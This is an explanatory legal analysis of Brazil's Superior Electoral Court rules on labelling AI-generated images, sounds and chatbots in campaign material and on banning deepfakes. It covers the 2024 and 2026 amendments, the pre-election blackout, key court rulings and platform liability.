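# Brazil's duty to label AI-generated content in election campaign material

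## What the rule requires and where it comes from

Brazil requires whoever is responsible for electoral propaganda to disclose when artificial intelligence (AI) has created or altered its images or sounds. In Brazilian law, "electoral propaganda" is a neutral term for campaign material that seeks votes, in any medium. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) adopted this labelling duty on 27 February 2024. The duty applied first in the municipal elections of October 2024 and then, with amended wording, in the general elections of October 2026. It is in Article 9º-B of Resolution 23.610/2019, the TSE's general rulebook on electoral propaganda.

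### A court that also writes the rules

The TSE is Brazil's highest electoral court. Below it, each state has a regional electoral court (TRE), and local electoral judges sit below the TREs. Cases involving the electoral offences in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.735, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) start at the TSE for presidential elections, at a TRE for all other federal and state contests, and before an electoral judge for municipal ones.

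Unusually for a court, the TSE also issues the binding rules for the elections it will later judge. This power comes from Article 23 of the Electoral Code and Articles 57-J and 105 of Law 9.504/1997, the general statute on elections. Under Article 105, the TSE may issue the instructions needed to carry out the law after hearing the political parties in public, but it may not restrict rights or create sanctions that the statute lacks. The article also provides that only resolutions published by 5 March of an election year apply to that year's vote. When the TSE addressed AI in early 2024, no statute limited the use of AI in campaigns.

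Preparation had begun the year before, when the TSE's president, Alexandre de Moraes, put Justice Cármen Lúcia in charge of the rules for the municipal elections. This made her the rapporteur, the judge who prepares a text and argues for it before the full court. Anyone could comment on the draft through an online form, according to O Jacaré's *Sugestões sobre regras para eleições municipais podem ser feitas até hoje* (2024), and the hearing on propaganda took place on 25 January.

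Cármen Lúcia's vote as rapporteur, printed with the signed version of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), counts the suggestions on the whole propaganda resolution, which covered many subjects besides AI. She accepted 58 suggestions, accepted another 96 in part and rejected 243. She explained that the court had adopted the idea of an accepted suggestion without copying its wording. The vote gives general reasons for the rejections: conflict with the constitution, statute or case law, no technical improvement, or a poor fit with the purpose of the rules. Some rejected suggestions merely repeated the draft. The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024), a table that sets the draft beside each suggestion, records only the outcome, so the reason for any single rejection has to be inferred.

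The court approved the text by majority on 27 February. The one partial dissent, by Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques, concerned the use of a rival's name as a paid search keyword, not the AI articles. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a technical note from a Brazilian law and policy institute, counts twelve resolutions approved that day and says they were published on 1 March, four days before the deadline.

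Resolution 23.732 amends a permanent set of rules. Since 2016 the TSE has issued its instructions for ordinary elections in this form, and it may change them only on listed grounds, such as new legislation or technological development. The labelling duty therefore did not lapse after October 2024 and would have applied in 2026 without further action by the court.

### Article 9º-B, phrase by phrase

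The opening sentence of Article 9º-B of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) requires a notice on "synthetic multimedia content" in any form of electoral propaganda. It covers content that AI has generated to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds, or to alter their speed. The duty applies whether or not the content is deceptive, and to flattering material as well as attacks. For example, a candidate who shows an AI picture of a hospital that does not yet exist must include the notice even if no voter would mistake the picture for a photograph. There are a few exemptions, for retouching, logos and customary photomontage.

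The draft covered content fabricated or manipulated with any digital technology, including AI. The TSE narrowed the duty when it accepted a suggestion to refer instead to AI-generated synthetic multimedia content. For example, the draft would have required a notice if a campaign used an ordinary video editor to slow down a clip of an opponent so that the speech sounded slurred. The 2024 wording probably did not, although other rules on false content might still have applied.

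Article 37 of the resolution defines both AI and synthetic content. AI is a computer system, built on logic, knowledge representation or machine learning, that takes input from people or machines and, with varying degrees of autonomy, produces synthetic content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs must serve objectives set in advance and be capable of influencing virtual or real environments. This definition is broad enough to cover image generators and much older software. Synthetic content is an "image, video, audio, text or virtual object" that digital technology has generated or significantly modified. The resolution does not specify how much modification is significant, which matters in borderline cases.

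Article 37 treats text as synthetic content, but the duty in Article 9º-B arises only when AI is used for images or sounds. A manifesto drafted by a chatbot therefore seems to fall outside the duty, as does a chatbot-drafted speech that the candidate delivers in person. If the campaign has a machine voice read the speech aloud, this exclusion no longer applies, because AI has created a sound. The rule for printed matter is a weak basis for extending the duty to text. Although it mentions "content produced by artificial intelligence" without limiting it to pictures, it only governs how to present a notice that the opening sentence already requires.

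Article 9º-B requires the person "responsible for the propaganda" to label it, but does not define that phrase. During the consultation, the TSE accepted one suggestion that named candidates, parties, party federations and coalitions, and another that placed the duty on "the user". It accepted in part a third that would have covered anyone directly responsible for producing and circulating the content, whether or not they were a candidate. The final wording is broad enough to cover all of these. Elsewhere, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.610, de 18 de dezembro de 2019* (2019) distinguishes the person responsible for spreading propaganda from the candidate who benefits, and fines the beneficiary only on proof of prior knowledge. On that reading, a supporter who makes and posts an AI video unprompted must label it, and the candidate is not responsible merely for benefiting from it. Richter (2026),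 in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported that the AI rules apply to candidates and parties, which is narrower than the article's wording.

The notice must be "explicit, prominent and accessible", but the rule does not define these terms. On an ordinary reading, an explicit notice uses words rather than an icon or a hidden signal in the file, and a prominent one stands out from the material around it. The TSE added "accessible" to the draft when it accepted part of a suggestion. The word seems to refer to voters with disabilities, and the requirement of audio description for images supports that reading. The same suggestion would have made campaigns state why they had used the technology, but the court left that out.

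The notice must state that the content is fabricated or manipulated and which technology was used. Cármen Lúcia did not explain in her vote why the technology must be named. The most likely reason is that voters learn very little from the word "manipulated" alone, since it covers a cropped background as well as an invented event. Naming the technology also gives an opponent or a judge something to check. One participant proposed the fixed phrase "Conteúdo editado" (edited content), which would have left out the technology. The TSE marked the proposal as partly accepted, but the resolution contains no fixed phrase and still requires the technology to be named. "Made with artificial intelligence" names a technology, but the article does not specify whether a campaign must also name the product it used.

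### The form of the notice in each medium

The first paragraph of Article 9º-B asks for a format that suits the medium and then sets out four cases:

- Audio carries the notice at the start.
- Still images carry a label, which the article glosses as a watermark, and a mention in the audio description, the narration that tells blind people what a picture shows.
- Video combines the requirements for audio and for still images.
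- Printed material carries the notice on every page or face that uses the AI content.

A campaign criticizing the city's drainage might use AI to generate a scene of a flooded street. It would be best to leave people out of the scene, because the separate deepfake ban in Article 9º-C covers synthetic audio and video even of invented people.

If a campaign uses AI to generate the sound of rain and of cars driving through water for a radio spot, the spot must open with a notice such as "the street sounds in this message were created with artificial intelligence". The TSE rejected a consultation participant's request to put the notice at the end of radio and television spots, as it had accepted several suggestions to put it at the beginning. The article does not specify how long the notice must last or how fast the announcer may read it.

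On a poster, the notice goes on the side that shows the AI-generated street scene. If a leaflet shows the scene on both sides, both need the notice, but a side with only an ordinary photograph does not. The resolution doesn't specify type size, contrast or position. Tiny grey letters in a corner would hardly be prominent, but a judge has to decide what counts as prominent. A poster is also a still image, but the rule for images requires an audio description, which can't be printed on paper, so the rule for print presumably applies instead.

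The same picture needs the label and the audio description when it is posted on a social network. The resolution does not specify whether the label must be on the picture or may appear in the text of the post. The word "watermark" suggests that it must be on the picture, but the TSE rejected a proposal to spell out the choice between a caption and lettering fixed in the content itself. It also refused to define a watermark as hard-to-remove information embedded in a file to check where it came from, which fits the view that the court had a visible mark in mind. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a note by members of three Brazilian non-profit groups, treats the watermark as only one example of a label, which would leave room for a banner or a line of text. It is also unclear whether written alternative text, which screen-reading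 software speaks aloud, counts as audio description.

The 30-second video needs the most labelling, with a notice at the start, a label on the picture and a mention in the audio description. If the flooded street appears only from seconds 10 to 15, the opening notice is still required, but the article does not specify whether the label must stay on screen for the full 30 seconds or just for those five. The proposal for the phrase "Conteúdo editado" also included requirements for a visible area and a visible length of time, but neither made it into the final text. A three-second spoken warning would take up a tenth of the spot, so campaigns have a reason to prefer the shortest wording that a court will accept. The article also applies the audio rule to silent video, and the sensible reading is that the written notice has to appear at the beginning.

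### Chatbots, avatars and politics outside the campaign

A campaign may also use AI to communicate with individual voters. The third paragraph of Article 9º-B applies the labelling duty to chatbots, avatars and other synthetic content used for this purpose. It also forbids simulating a conversation with the candidate or another real person, even if the content is labelled. For example, a messaging assistant may explain the candidate's transport plan if a notice identifies it as an automated service of the campaign and names the technology, but it may not answer as though the candidate were typing.

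The rule does cover text from chatbots, since most chatbots communicate only in writing. A campaign must include a disclosure when a chatbot sends a voter a paragraph, but apparently not when it prints the same paragraph on a leaflet. This difference makes some sense, because a person in a conversation can be mistaken about who they are talking to. None of the four cases describes a text chat, so the only requirement for the disclosure's format is the general one that it suit the medium. Campaigns must decide for themselves whether one notice at the start is enough or whether a long exchange needs reminders.

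The suggestion behind this paragraph was stricter and would have limited chatbots and candidate avatars to questions and answers programmed in advance. It would also have banned chatbots that use text from large language models to stand in for candidates. The TSE marked the suggestion "accepted", but the resolution kept only the concern about impersonation and does not ban freely generated answers.

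Under Article 3º-C, political and electoral content published outside the campaign period must follow the same rules on AI, as far as they are applicable. The obligation falls on platforms (social networks, video sites, messaging services) as well as on the people and entities that create and spread the content. In 2026, electoral propaganda began on 16 August (O Popular, *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial*, 2026), so Article 3º-C governed the months before. Its wording also covers years without an election.

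The rule's scope depends on what "political-electoral" means. The resolution defines the term broadly in Article 27-A, on the transparency of paid political content, to include parties, holders of elective office, government proposals and bills in the legislature. Formally, this definition applies only to Article 27-A. But Article 3º-C refers to that article in the same sentence as the AI rules, and it would be odd for one phrase to have two meanings there. If the definition also covers the AI rules, an AI-generated video against a tax bill needs a notice even in a year without an election. During the consultation, the TSE rejected a version limited to content that mentions an intended candidacy or praises a would-be candidate, which suggests that the breadth was deliberate.

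### The wording of 2026

The TSE returned to the article two years later, again just before the deadline, with Justice Nunes Marques as rapporteur. The court held a public hearing on 4 February 2026 and received 326 contributions on the propaganda resolution. On 2 March it unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026).

The opening sentence of Article 9º-B now covers content generated by AI "or equivalent technology", and the rule for printed material has the same addition. The opening sentence also now requires the notice to state "which technology was used", instead of the earlier "the technology used". Nunes Marques did not explain either change in his vote.

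Adding "equivalent technology" has the larger effect, because a campaign can no longer avoid the duty by arguing that its software fails some element of the definition in Article 37. The TSE did not define the phrase, so its scope is uncertain. It clearly covers a tool that clones a voice by some method other than machine learning. The slowed-down clip from an ordinary editor is harder to classify, because it may mislead just as well, but a speed control is not naturally described as equivalent to AI. The change to "which technology" restores the phrasing of the original 2024 draft. It suggests that campaigns should be specific about the technology, though it still does not require them to name a product.

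The court also added a blackout period around the vote, during which no new AI content showing candidates or public figures may appear, even if labelled. Platforms that sell paid promotion of political content must now offer a field where advertisers can declare the use of AI. This idea appears in the TSE's table of contributions for 2026. Its proposer argued that the field would make it easier for candidates and parties to comply, and the court accepted the proposal in part. Another participant wanted platforms to require a declaration from every user at upload and to run automatic detection of synthetic content. The court marked this proposal as partly accepted too, but the resolution includes neither requirement.

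Filling in the field does not replace the notice, because the new paragraph expressly keeps the requirements on the notice's form. The paragraph applies only to services that sell promotion, so a supporter who posts the flooded street on a platform without such a service may never see a prompt but must still add the same label.

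## What needs no label, and what a label cannot make lawful

Article 9º-B exempts some uses of AI from the notice. Article 9º-C and the blackout period that the TSE added in 2026 prohibit other uses, even if a campaign labels them clearly.

### The exemptions

Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, reproduce the second paragraph of Article 9º-B in full. It lifts the labelling duty for:

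- adjustments meant to improve the quality of an image or sound
- graphic elements of visual identity, vignettes (the short sequences that open or close a broadcast) and logos
- marketing devices customary in campaigns, such as a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to be in a single photograph

Campaigns did all of these things long before generative AI, and a notice on every cleaned-up recording would soon teach voters to ignore notices.

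The exemption for quality depends on the adjustment's purpose, not on how the software works. A program that removes traffic noise from a recorded speech is plainly exempt. Other programs repair a bad recording by generating the voice again from a model of the speaker's voice. If the words stay the same, a campaign can argue that it has only improved the sound. That argument fails if the program guesses at words the microphone missed, because voters may then hear something the candidate never said. Even an accurate regeneration is risky, because the exemption removes only the duty to label. The ban on synthetic voices in Article 9º-C has no exception for quality.

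Portraits raise the same problem. Brightening a dark photograph improves it, but taking twenty years off a candidate's face changes voters' impression of the candidate's age and perhaps health, so an AI-rejuvenated poster probably needs a label. In a video, the same treatment alters a person's image and may count as a deepfake.

The definition of synthetic content uses the word "significantly" without defining it, so a judge could measure either how much of the file has changed or how much its meaning has changed. These measures can give different results. Noise removal may alter every instant of a recording and leave the message intact. A new digit in a graph changes very little of the file but may reverse the message. Measuring the change in meaning fits the exemptions better, because they cover even extensive changes that only improve quality.

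The montage exemption covers pictures of "candidates and supporters". A campaign may therefore show a candidate beside a mayor who has endorsed them, without a notice, even if the two were never in the same room. The picture shows a meeting that never happened, but the support it conveys is real. If the mayor has endorsed nobody, the exemption no longer fits, and the montage may break the ban on spreading false facts. The exemption is also limited to photographs, so it does not cover a montage animated to show the two embracing, which is a synthetic video of real people.

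What counts as "customary" could change, as AI pictures are themselves becoming routine in campaigns. If routine use were enough, the exemption would eventually cancel the duty to label, so the mention of photomontage is better read as limiting the kind of device the TSE meant to exempt.

The rules on electoral propaganda also do not apply to messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups (Article 33 of the propaganda resolution, as the TSE amended it in 2026). A voter who forwards an unlabelled AI picture to a family group therefore does not breach the labelling duty.

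### What Article 9º-C forbids

Article 9º-C contains two prohibitions. The first, in its opening sentence, bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads demonstrably false or decontextualized facts and could harm the balance of the election or the integrity of the electoral process. It covers every medium and technique, including still pictures and ordinary editing. A label does not lift this ban, although a campaign might argue that an honestly labeled picture presents nothing as fact.

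That argument is stronger for some pictures than for others. In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), decided in August, Justice André Mendonça distinguished political criticism from factual accusation. Criticism expresses a value judgment or a rhetorical association and may be harsh. An accusation attributes a specific, checkable act to a candidate, such as taking money from a criminal organization, and needs some minimum basis in reality. Under this distinction, a labelled AI picture of a rival in prison clothes could pass as criticism of the rival's alliances, but a picture of the rival accepting a suitcase of cash from a known criminal would be much harder to defend.

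The second prohibition is the deepfake ban in the first paragraph. It covers synthetic audio and video that creates, replaces or alters someone's image or voice in order to help or harm a candidacy. The person may be living, dead or fictitious, and consent makes no difference, so candidates may not clone even their own voices to mass-produce personal greetings. The ban does not cover still images, so an AI photograph of a rival generally needs a label, whereas an AI video of the same scene would be illegal.

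| AI content in electoral propaganda | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Noise removed from a real speech | Exempt |
| Photomontage of a candidate and a real supporter | Exempt |
| Street scene without people | Label |
| Still picture of a rival in an invented scene | Label |
| Cartoon character in a video | Label |
| Realistic invented character praising a candidate in a video | Banned |
| Candidate's own cloned voice | Banned, even with consent and a label |

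The entries marked "label" apply only to content that spreads no harmful falsehood. The distinction between cartoons and realistic characters comes from a September 2026 ruling, since the text of the ban does not mention degrees of realism. The table omits generic machine voices that aren't modelled on a real person because their legal status is uncertain. A radio spot read by a synthetic announcer may be illegal if the announcer counts as a fictitious person. Otherwise, the spot needs only the notice.

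Three election lawyers, Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), object in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the labelling duty and the deepfake ban use the same verbs ("create", "replace", "alter"), with no working test to separate what a campaign may do with a label from what it may not do at all. They cite a 2024 case from São Paulo, where mayoral candidate Tabata Amaral's campaign used a deepfake and then replaced it with a piece made with a different, permitted technique. The legal challenge failed. They also think the ban is too broad, because it covers dubbing and avatars that could make campaigning cheaper and more accessible.

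The lawyers propose banning content that reuses identifiable existing material to simulate a real person, and allowing, with a label, new content that imitates nobody in particular, such as scenery and invented narrators. The part about imitation is easy to apply, but the part about existing material is not. The lawyers themselves say that the two kinds of software now produce results that look alike. A judge would therefore have to find out how a campaign had made a video before knowing which rule applied. The lawyers' professional association sent the proposals to the TSE for the February 2026 hearings. The amendments the court adopted in March did not change the wording of the deepfake ban.

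### A fine for four celebrities

Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that they appeared to endorse him. The complaint also alleged that the video did not disclose the use of AI. An electoral judge fined Leitão R$15,000, but the regional court of Ceará overturned the fine because it thought the video could not help or harm a candidacy.

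A single TSE justice restored the fine, and the court unanimously upheld that decision on 8 May 2026 in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). Leitão's lawyers had argued that the video was an obvious joke with crude editing, that freedom of expression protects satire, and that regional courts had counted content as a deepfake only if it appeared true. They also argued that the deepfake ban depended on the opening sentence of Article 9º-C and so applied only to harmful falsehoods.

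Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the rapporteur, rejected these arguments. He wrote that the ban has an "objective nature" and that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough to break it, without proof that the video could mislead voters. He cited a 2025 decision in which Mendonça upheld a fine for a fake Donald Trump endorsement.

A label is meant to prevent deception, so if deception is irrelevant, the label should be too. The court did not have to settle this point because the video in the complaint had no label. But its reasoning would make it hard for a campaign to defend a deepfake by pointing to a "made with AI" label.

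By contrast, the August judgment that contains Mendonça's distinction between criticism and accusation required a label. In June 2026, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy, posted an Instagram video of an imaginary football match in which President Lula's team beat that of Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, then a prospective presidential candidate. The players closely resembled the real politicians, and Mendonça found no clear notice that AI had made the scene. He ordered the post's removal within 24 hours and told Farias not to republish it without a label. The court unanimously confirmed this interim order on 14 August.

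The order implies that a labelled version could go back online, even though a realistic synthetic video of living politicians, made to damage one of them, seems to fit the wording of the deepfake ban. Mendonça relied on the missing label and did not decide whether the video was a deepfake. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the removal but wrote separately that Farias had broken both the labelling rule and the deepfake ban. In his view these are independent offences, and neither requires proof that the content could deceive.

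### The avatar at the convention

The case that forced the court to define a deepfake began at the Liberal Party (PL) national convention on 25 July 2026. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that the party showed an AI version of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, supporting the presidential candidacy of his son Flávio. The avatar described itself as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). It also said that it was a simulation.

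The federation of Lula's Workers' Party and two allies asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video, arguing that it was electoral propaganda before the permitted date and that the deepfake ban applied to it. Flávio Bolsonaro's side replied that the video was not propaganda, because the convention was a party event, and that a clearly labelled simulation was not a deepfake. The Next Web's *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* called the argument about labelling "difficult to dismiss" if the definition depends on deception, but also noted that a message can be entirely open about its artificial origin and still persuade. The video also carried the words of a politician whom the courts had barred from communicating with the public.

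A week before the ruling, Mendonça proposed that a deepfake must be realistic enough to create a "false perception of authenticity", as Crítica's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026) reported. Under that definition, a label would have made a video less likely to count as a deepfake, because viewers who have just heard an avatar call itself a simulation are less likely to take it for a recording.

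On 1 September the TSE refused the federation's request by 4 votes to 3. It also adopted general criteria, which Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) set out:

- A deepfake is content that AI has created or manipulated with enough realism to simulate a real recording. Its purpose must be to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or expression of a person, who may be living, dead or fictitious.
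- The deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda.
- Streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn a statement of support made there into early propaganda. Judges must consider its content, language, audience and context.

The definition also covers "equivalent technology", according to AP (2026). News reports differ on which decision had a 5–2 majority. Meio News and TVT News say it was the limit to electoral propaganda, while AP says it was the definition.

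The court decided the case on the basis of the convention setting. Justice Nunes Marques, by then the court's president and the rapporteur, regarded the convention as a closed event even though it was broadcast on YouTube. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) quotes him as saying that a statement of political support to party members "is not necessarily to be confused with propaganda directed at the electorate". He added that using AI at a convention did not in itself show an intention to get around electoral law. TVT News reports a further reason, that the avatar had not explicitly asked for votes. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined him.

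Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. They thought the AI manipulation should count whether or not anyone had asked for votes. According to Meio News, only Cueva and Azevedo Marques opposed limiting the ban to propaganda. Aranha apparently accepted that limit and still voted against the PL, which suggests she considered the video propaganda.

The dissenters had a good argument that a party streaming its convention on YouTube is speaking to anyone who cares to watch, and that a former president's appeal on behalf of a presidential candidate has an obvious electoral purpose. The majority's best reply is that parties hold conventions to choose candidates, and that members must be free to support one another there. This explains why a convention speech is not propaganda, but it is a less convincing reason to let a synthetic person give the speech.

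Press reports do not list the label among the reasons for the result, and the criteria do not mention a label. A notice on the screen may keep viewers from being deceived, but it does not make a face look less real. The ruling therefore does not support putting a labelled, realistic avatar in a campaign's television advertising, which would be electoral propaganda and subject to the ban.

The results of the Leitão and Bolsonaro cases are compatible, because the court treated the TikTok video as propaganda and the avatar as something else, but the reasoning is harder to reconcile. In May the court fined Leitão without asking how real his celebrities looked, although his lawyers had argued that the ban did not cover crude fakes. In September it made realism part of the definition. The ban may still be "objective" in that a judge examines the video itself and needs no evidence of its effect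 on voters. But a judge applying the September criteria to Leitão's video would first have to decide whether it could pass for a real recording, and if the editing was as crude as his lawyers claimed, Leitão might have escaped the fine. Cueva, who wrote the May judgment, was the first to dissent in September. Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira were in the majority both times.

Limiting the ban to propaganda also weakens Article 3º-C, which extends the AI rules beyond the campaign period. If deepfakes that are not propaganda are lawful, the article adds little to the deepfake ban except where a judge finds early propaganda, as Mendonça provisionally did in the Farias case. The labelling duty uses the same term, "electoral propaganda", so a party could now argue that its convention videos need no label either.

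### The days around the vote

Under the TSE's 2026 text, the blackout runs from 72 hours before the end of voting to 24 hours after it. Polls closed at 5 p.m. Brasília time on Sunday 4 October, so the blackout began on Thursday afternoon and ended on Monday afternoon. It covers first publication, republishing and paid promotion, and applies to the image, voice and expression of a candidate or public figure.

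The blackout mainly affects content that a label would otherwise make lawful, such as AI photographs and cartoons of candidates, because realistic AI video of people was already illegal in propaganda. The flooded street without people may still appear during the blackout, with its notice. The court did not define "new", but sharing a labelled picture from the previous week seems to be allowed because the picture is not new. A campaign that crops the picture or adds a caption takes a risk.

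The exemptions may not apply during the blackout, because they lift the general labelling duty and the rules on the form of the notice, while the blackout is in a separate paragraph. Read literally, the blackout could therefore cover an AI-made montage of a candidate and a supporter that needed no label before it began. In his vote as rapporteur, Nunes Marques described the rule slightly more narrowly, as a limit on content that modifies a person's image, voice or expression, whereas the text covers content that merely uses them.

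He wanted the blackout to exclude "unwanted surprises in the most critical period of the electoral process". If a fake appears on the eve of the vote, a candidate has almost no time to answer it and a court has almost no time to order its removal. This explains why the rule covers only new content, but it is a weaker reason to ban a labelled cartoon. The broad wording does mean that platforms and judges don't have to decide, in the last three days, whether each picture is realistic, misleading or properly labelled.

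## How the duty is enforced and breaches are proved

The first consequence of a missing label is immediate removal, which the fourth paragraph of Article 9º-B requires either on the platform's own initiative or by court order. The same rule covers campaign chatbots that are not disclosed as chatbots or that impersonate the candidate. In 2026 the TSE extended it to content that breaks the blackout.

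### From complaint to removal

Parties, coalitions and candidates may file complaints about propaganda with the electoral courts under Article 96 of Law 9.504/1997. Voters can report posts to the platform through a channel that the TSE's 2024 resolution requires. The TSE's 2026 text adds a separate reporting tool for candidates and parties. Judges may also order removal without a complaint, under what Brazilian law calls their "police power" over propaganda.

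The PL complained to the TSE about an AI football video that Lindbergh Farias posted on 13 June 2026 to an Instagram profile with about 727,000 followers. The caption linked Flávio Bolsonaro's family to militias. According to the PL, the video had drawn 30,600 views and 283 shares. The party asked the TSE to remove the post, forbid its republication, warn other platforms and order automatic blocking by hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognize copies of a file.

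An urgent order requires a complaint that is probably well founded and a risk of harm from delay. In the TSE's decision of 14 August, André Mendonça found both. He started from the principle that courts should interfere as little as possible in political debate, and he accepted that satire and football metaphors do not in themselves justify an order. In his view, the missing notice justified one, and the video's playful tone did not remove the risk of deception, since people often watch short videos out of context and with little attention. He found a risk of harm because of the post's reach and the difficulty of undoing the effects of a video that spreads quickly.

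The order covered only one Instagram address and any substantially equivalent unlabelled post by Farias, who would face a daily fine only if he disobeyed. Mendonça refused the hash-blocking and the warnings to other platforms for the time being, because they could also suppress legitimate criticism and reporting on the dispute. The PL could ask again if it found specific copies, coordinated sharing or an attempt to evade the order.

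This restraint protects speech, but it leaves the complainant to hunt for copies on other people's profiles.

### Fines and the loss of a mandate

Removal does a campaign little harm if most of the intended audience has already seen the video. A fine would be a stronger deterrent, but the resolution does not clearly provide one for a missing label. Article 9º-H provides that removal does not rule out a fine for breaches of Article 9º (checking information before using it) and Article 9º-C (harmful falsehoods and deepfakes), but it does not mention Article 9º-B, which contains the labelling duty.

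The fine comes from Article 57-D of Law 9.504/1997 and ranges from R$5,000 to R$30,000. The article covers online anonymity, but the TSE has extended it to disinformation by people who post under their own names. Extending it to every missing label would be harder to justify, because an accurate but unlabelled AI image of a planned hospital is neither anonymous nor disinformation.

The closest case is *Recurso Eleitoral (11548)* (2025), in which the regional court of Paraíba (TRE-PB) unanimously upheld a fine of R$6,500 against Mônica Costa, a candidate for the town council of Pocinhos. She had posted an Instagram story, with no AI notice, in which the television presenter William Bonner appeared to call her the best council candidate of 2024. Costa argued that she had been too busy to realize the video was artificial, that it was online for only 24 hours, and that the law provided no fine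 for deepfakes. The court held that she was responsible for what her campaign published, whether or not she meant to deceive.

The court says that many precedents support a fine for propaganda that breaches Article 9º-B. But the two it cites concern false information. In one, a candidate announced that his registration had been approved when courts had refused it. Costa's video was also a deepfake, which is enough to explain the fine.

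Two other rulings that TRE-PB quotes leave the question open. In Paraná, the regional court found that a manipulated image lacked the required notice, but the R$5,000 fine it upheld was for a separate offence, a private individual's paid promotion of the post. In Amazonas, the court rejected a complaint because the platform had automatically added a visible AI label. It held that such a label meets the duty if voters can see and understand it and the content poses no concrete risk to their freedom of choice or to equality between candidates. This reading is generous, because the article places the duty on whoever is responsible for the propaganda.

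None of these rulings imposes a fine for a missing label alone. Justice Azevedo Marques's view that a missing label is an offence in itself would support such a fine, but he does not identify a penalty in his opinion in the Farias case.

Article 9º-B also allows an inquiry under the second paragraph of Article 9º-C, which treats harmful falsehoods and deepfakes as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. The penalty, the most serious a candidate faces, is loss of registration or, after the election, of office. Since the second paragraph names only breaches of Article 9º-C, the better reading is that the inquiry covers whether the unlabelled content also broke one of that article's bans.

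A separate rule on electoral offences, which the TSE (2026) amended in March, is broader. It classifies any use of AI-generated content "in violation of electoral rules" as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. Read literally, the rule covers a missing label. Removing a mayor from office over one unlabelled street scene would be disproportionate, but a candidate whose campaign systematically hid its use of AI would face a greater risk of removal.

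### What platforms must do without a court order

Article 9º-E makes platforms jointly liable, under civil and administrative law, if they fail to remove certain content immediately during the election period. Under item V, this includes content that breaches the labelling rules and, since 2026, synthetic content that the resolution bans outright.

The article does not specify what "immediately" is counted from. Boselli and colleagues list four possibilities: publication, the platform's own awareness that the content is unlawful, a private notice, or a court order. The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* describes the duty as starting with notification, which is workable but not stated in the legal text.

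Articles 28 and 9º-E appear to conflict on paid posts. Under Article 28, a platform is liable for promoted content only if it disobeys a specific court order. The TSE added four exceptions in 2026, including attacks on the voting system and political violence against women, but missing labels are not among them. If a campaign pays to promote an unlabelled video, Article 9º-E appears to require the platform to remove it without an order, while Article 28 appears to make the platform liable only if it disobeys one. Boselli and colleagues urged the TSE to state which rule prevails.

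The TSE's authority to impose this liability at all is also disputed. Brazil's internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet, made platforms liable for users' content only if they ignored a court order to remove it, and the elections statute has a similar rule. Observatorio Legislativo CELE's *Judicial Activism or Democratic Safeguard?*, an analysis of the 2024 resolution, argues that a court's instructions may fill in the details of federal law but may not contradict it. It adds that the draft the TSE put out for consultation did not include Article 9º-E, so participants could not comment on it.

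One reply is that the Supreme Court has already accepted strong TSE powers over online content. Leite and Azeredo note that in December 2023 it upheld a 2022 resolution that let the TSE order the removal of false claims about the electoral process within two hours. But that resolution dealt with removal by court order, so it only weakly supports making platforms liable without such an order.

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platform liability is more useful to the TSE. The court held the Marco Civil rule partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. In general, a platform may now be liable if it ignores a private notice, although liability for offences against honour still requires a court order. According to the text quoted by Boselli and colleagues, the ruling also leaves electoral legislation and the TSE's own rules applicable. This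 undermines the objection based on the Marco Civil and treats TSE rules as a legitimate source of law on the subject. The conflict with the elections statute remains, because the ruling also preserves that statute's requirement of a court order.

Liability gives platforms a reason to remove too much content. Leite and Azeredo imagine a genuine old video in which a candidate argues against their current position. The candidate reports it as unlabelled AI, and the platform removes it to avoid a penalty before the person who posted it can reply. They suggest giving that person 12 or 24 hours to respond in doubtful cases and removing content immediately only in obvious ones, such as incitement to violence. The 2026 text requires platforms to give reasons and allow an appeal only in the four exceptions for paid content, so it does not clearly protect the person who posted the video.

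Fernando Neisser, who teaches electoral law at FGV São Paulo, doubts that platforms can comply with the rule. If users and courts can't identify AI content and even the Federal Police struggle, he asked in The Rio Times, "how can we expect Instagram to detect it?" He also criticized the rules for placing almost no obligations on the companies that build AI systems. Missing labels are especially hard for a platform to police because it has to determine whether AI made a video, whether the video is electoral propaganda, and whether an exemption applies.

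Paid political posts have a field for declaring AI use. If the advertiser declares it, the platform can check for a notice without analysing the video. A false denial can delay detection, but it leaves a record that an opponent could use in court.

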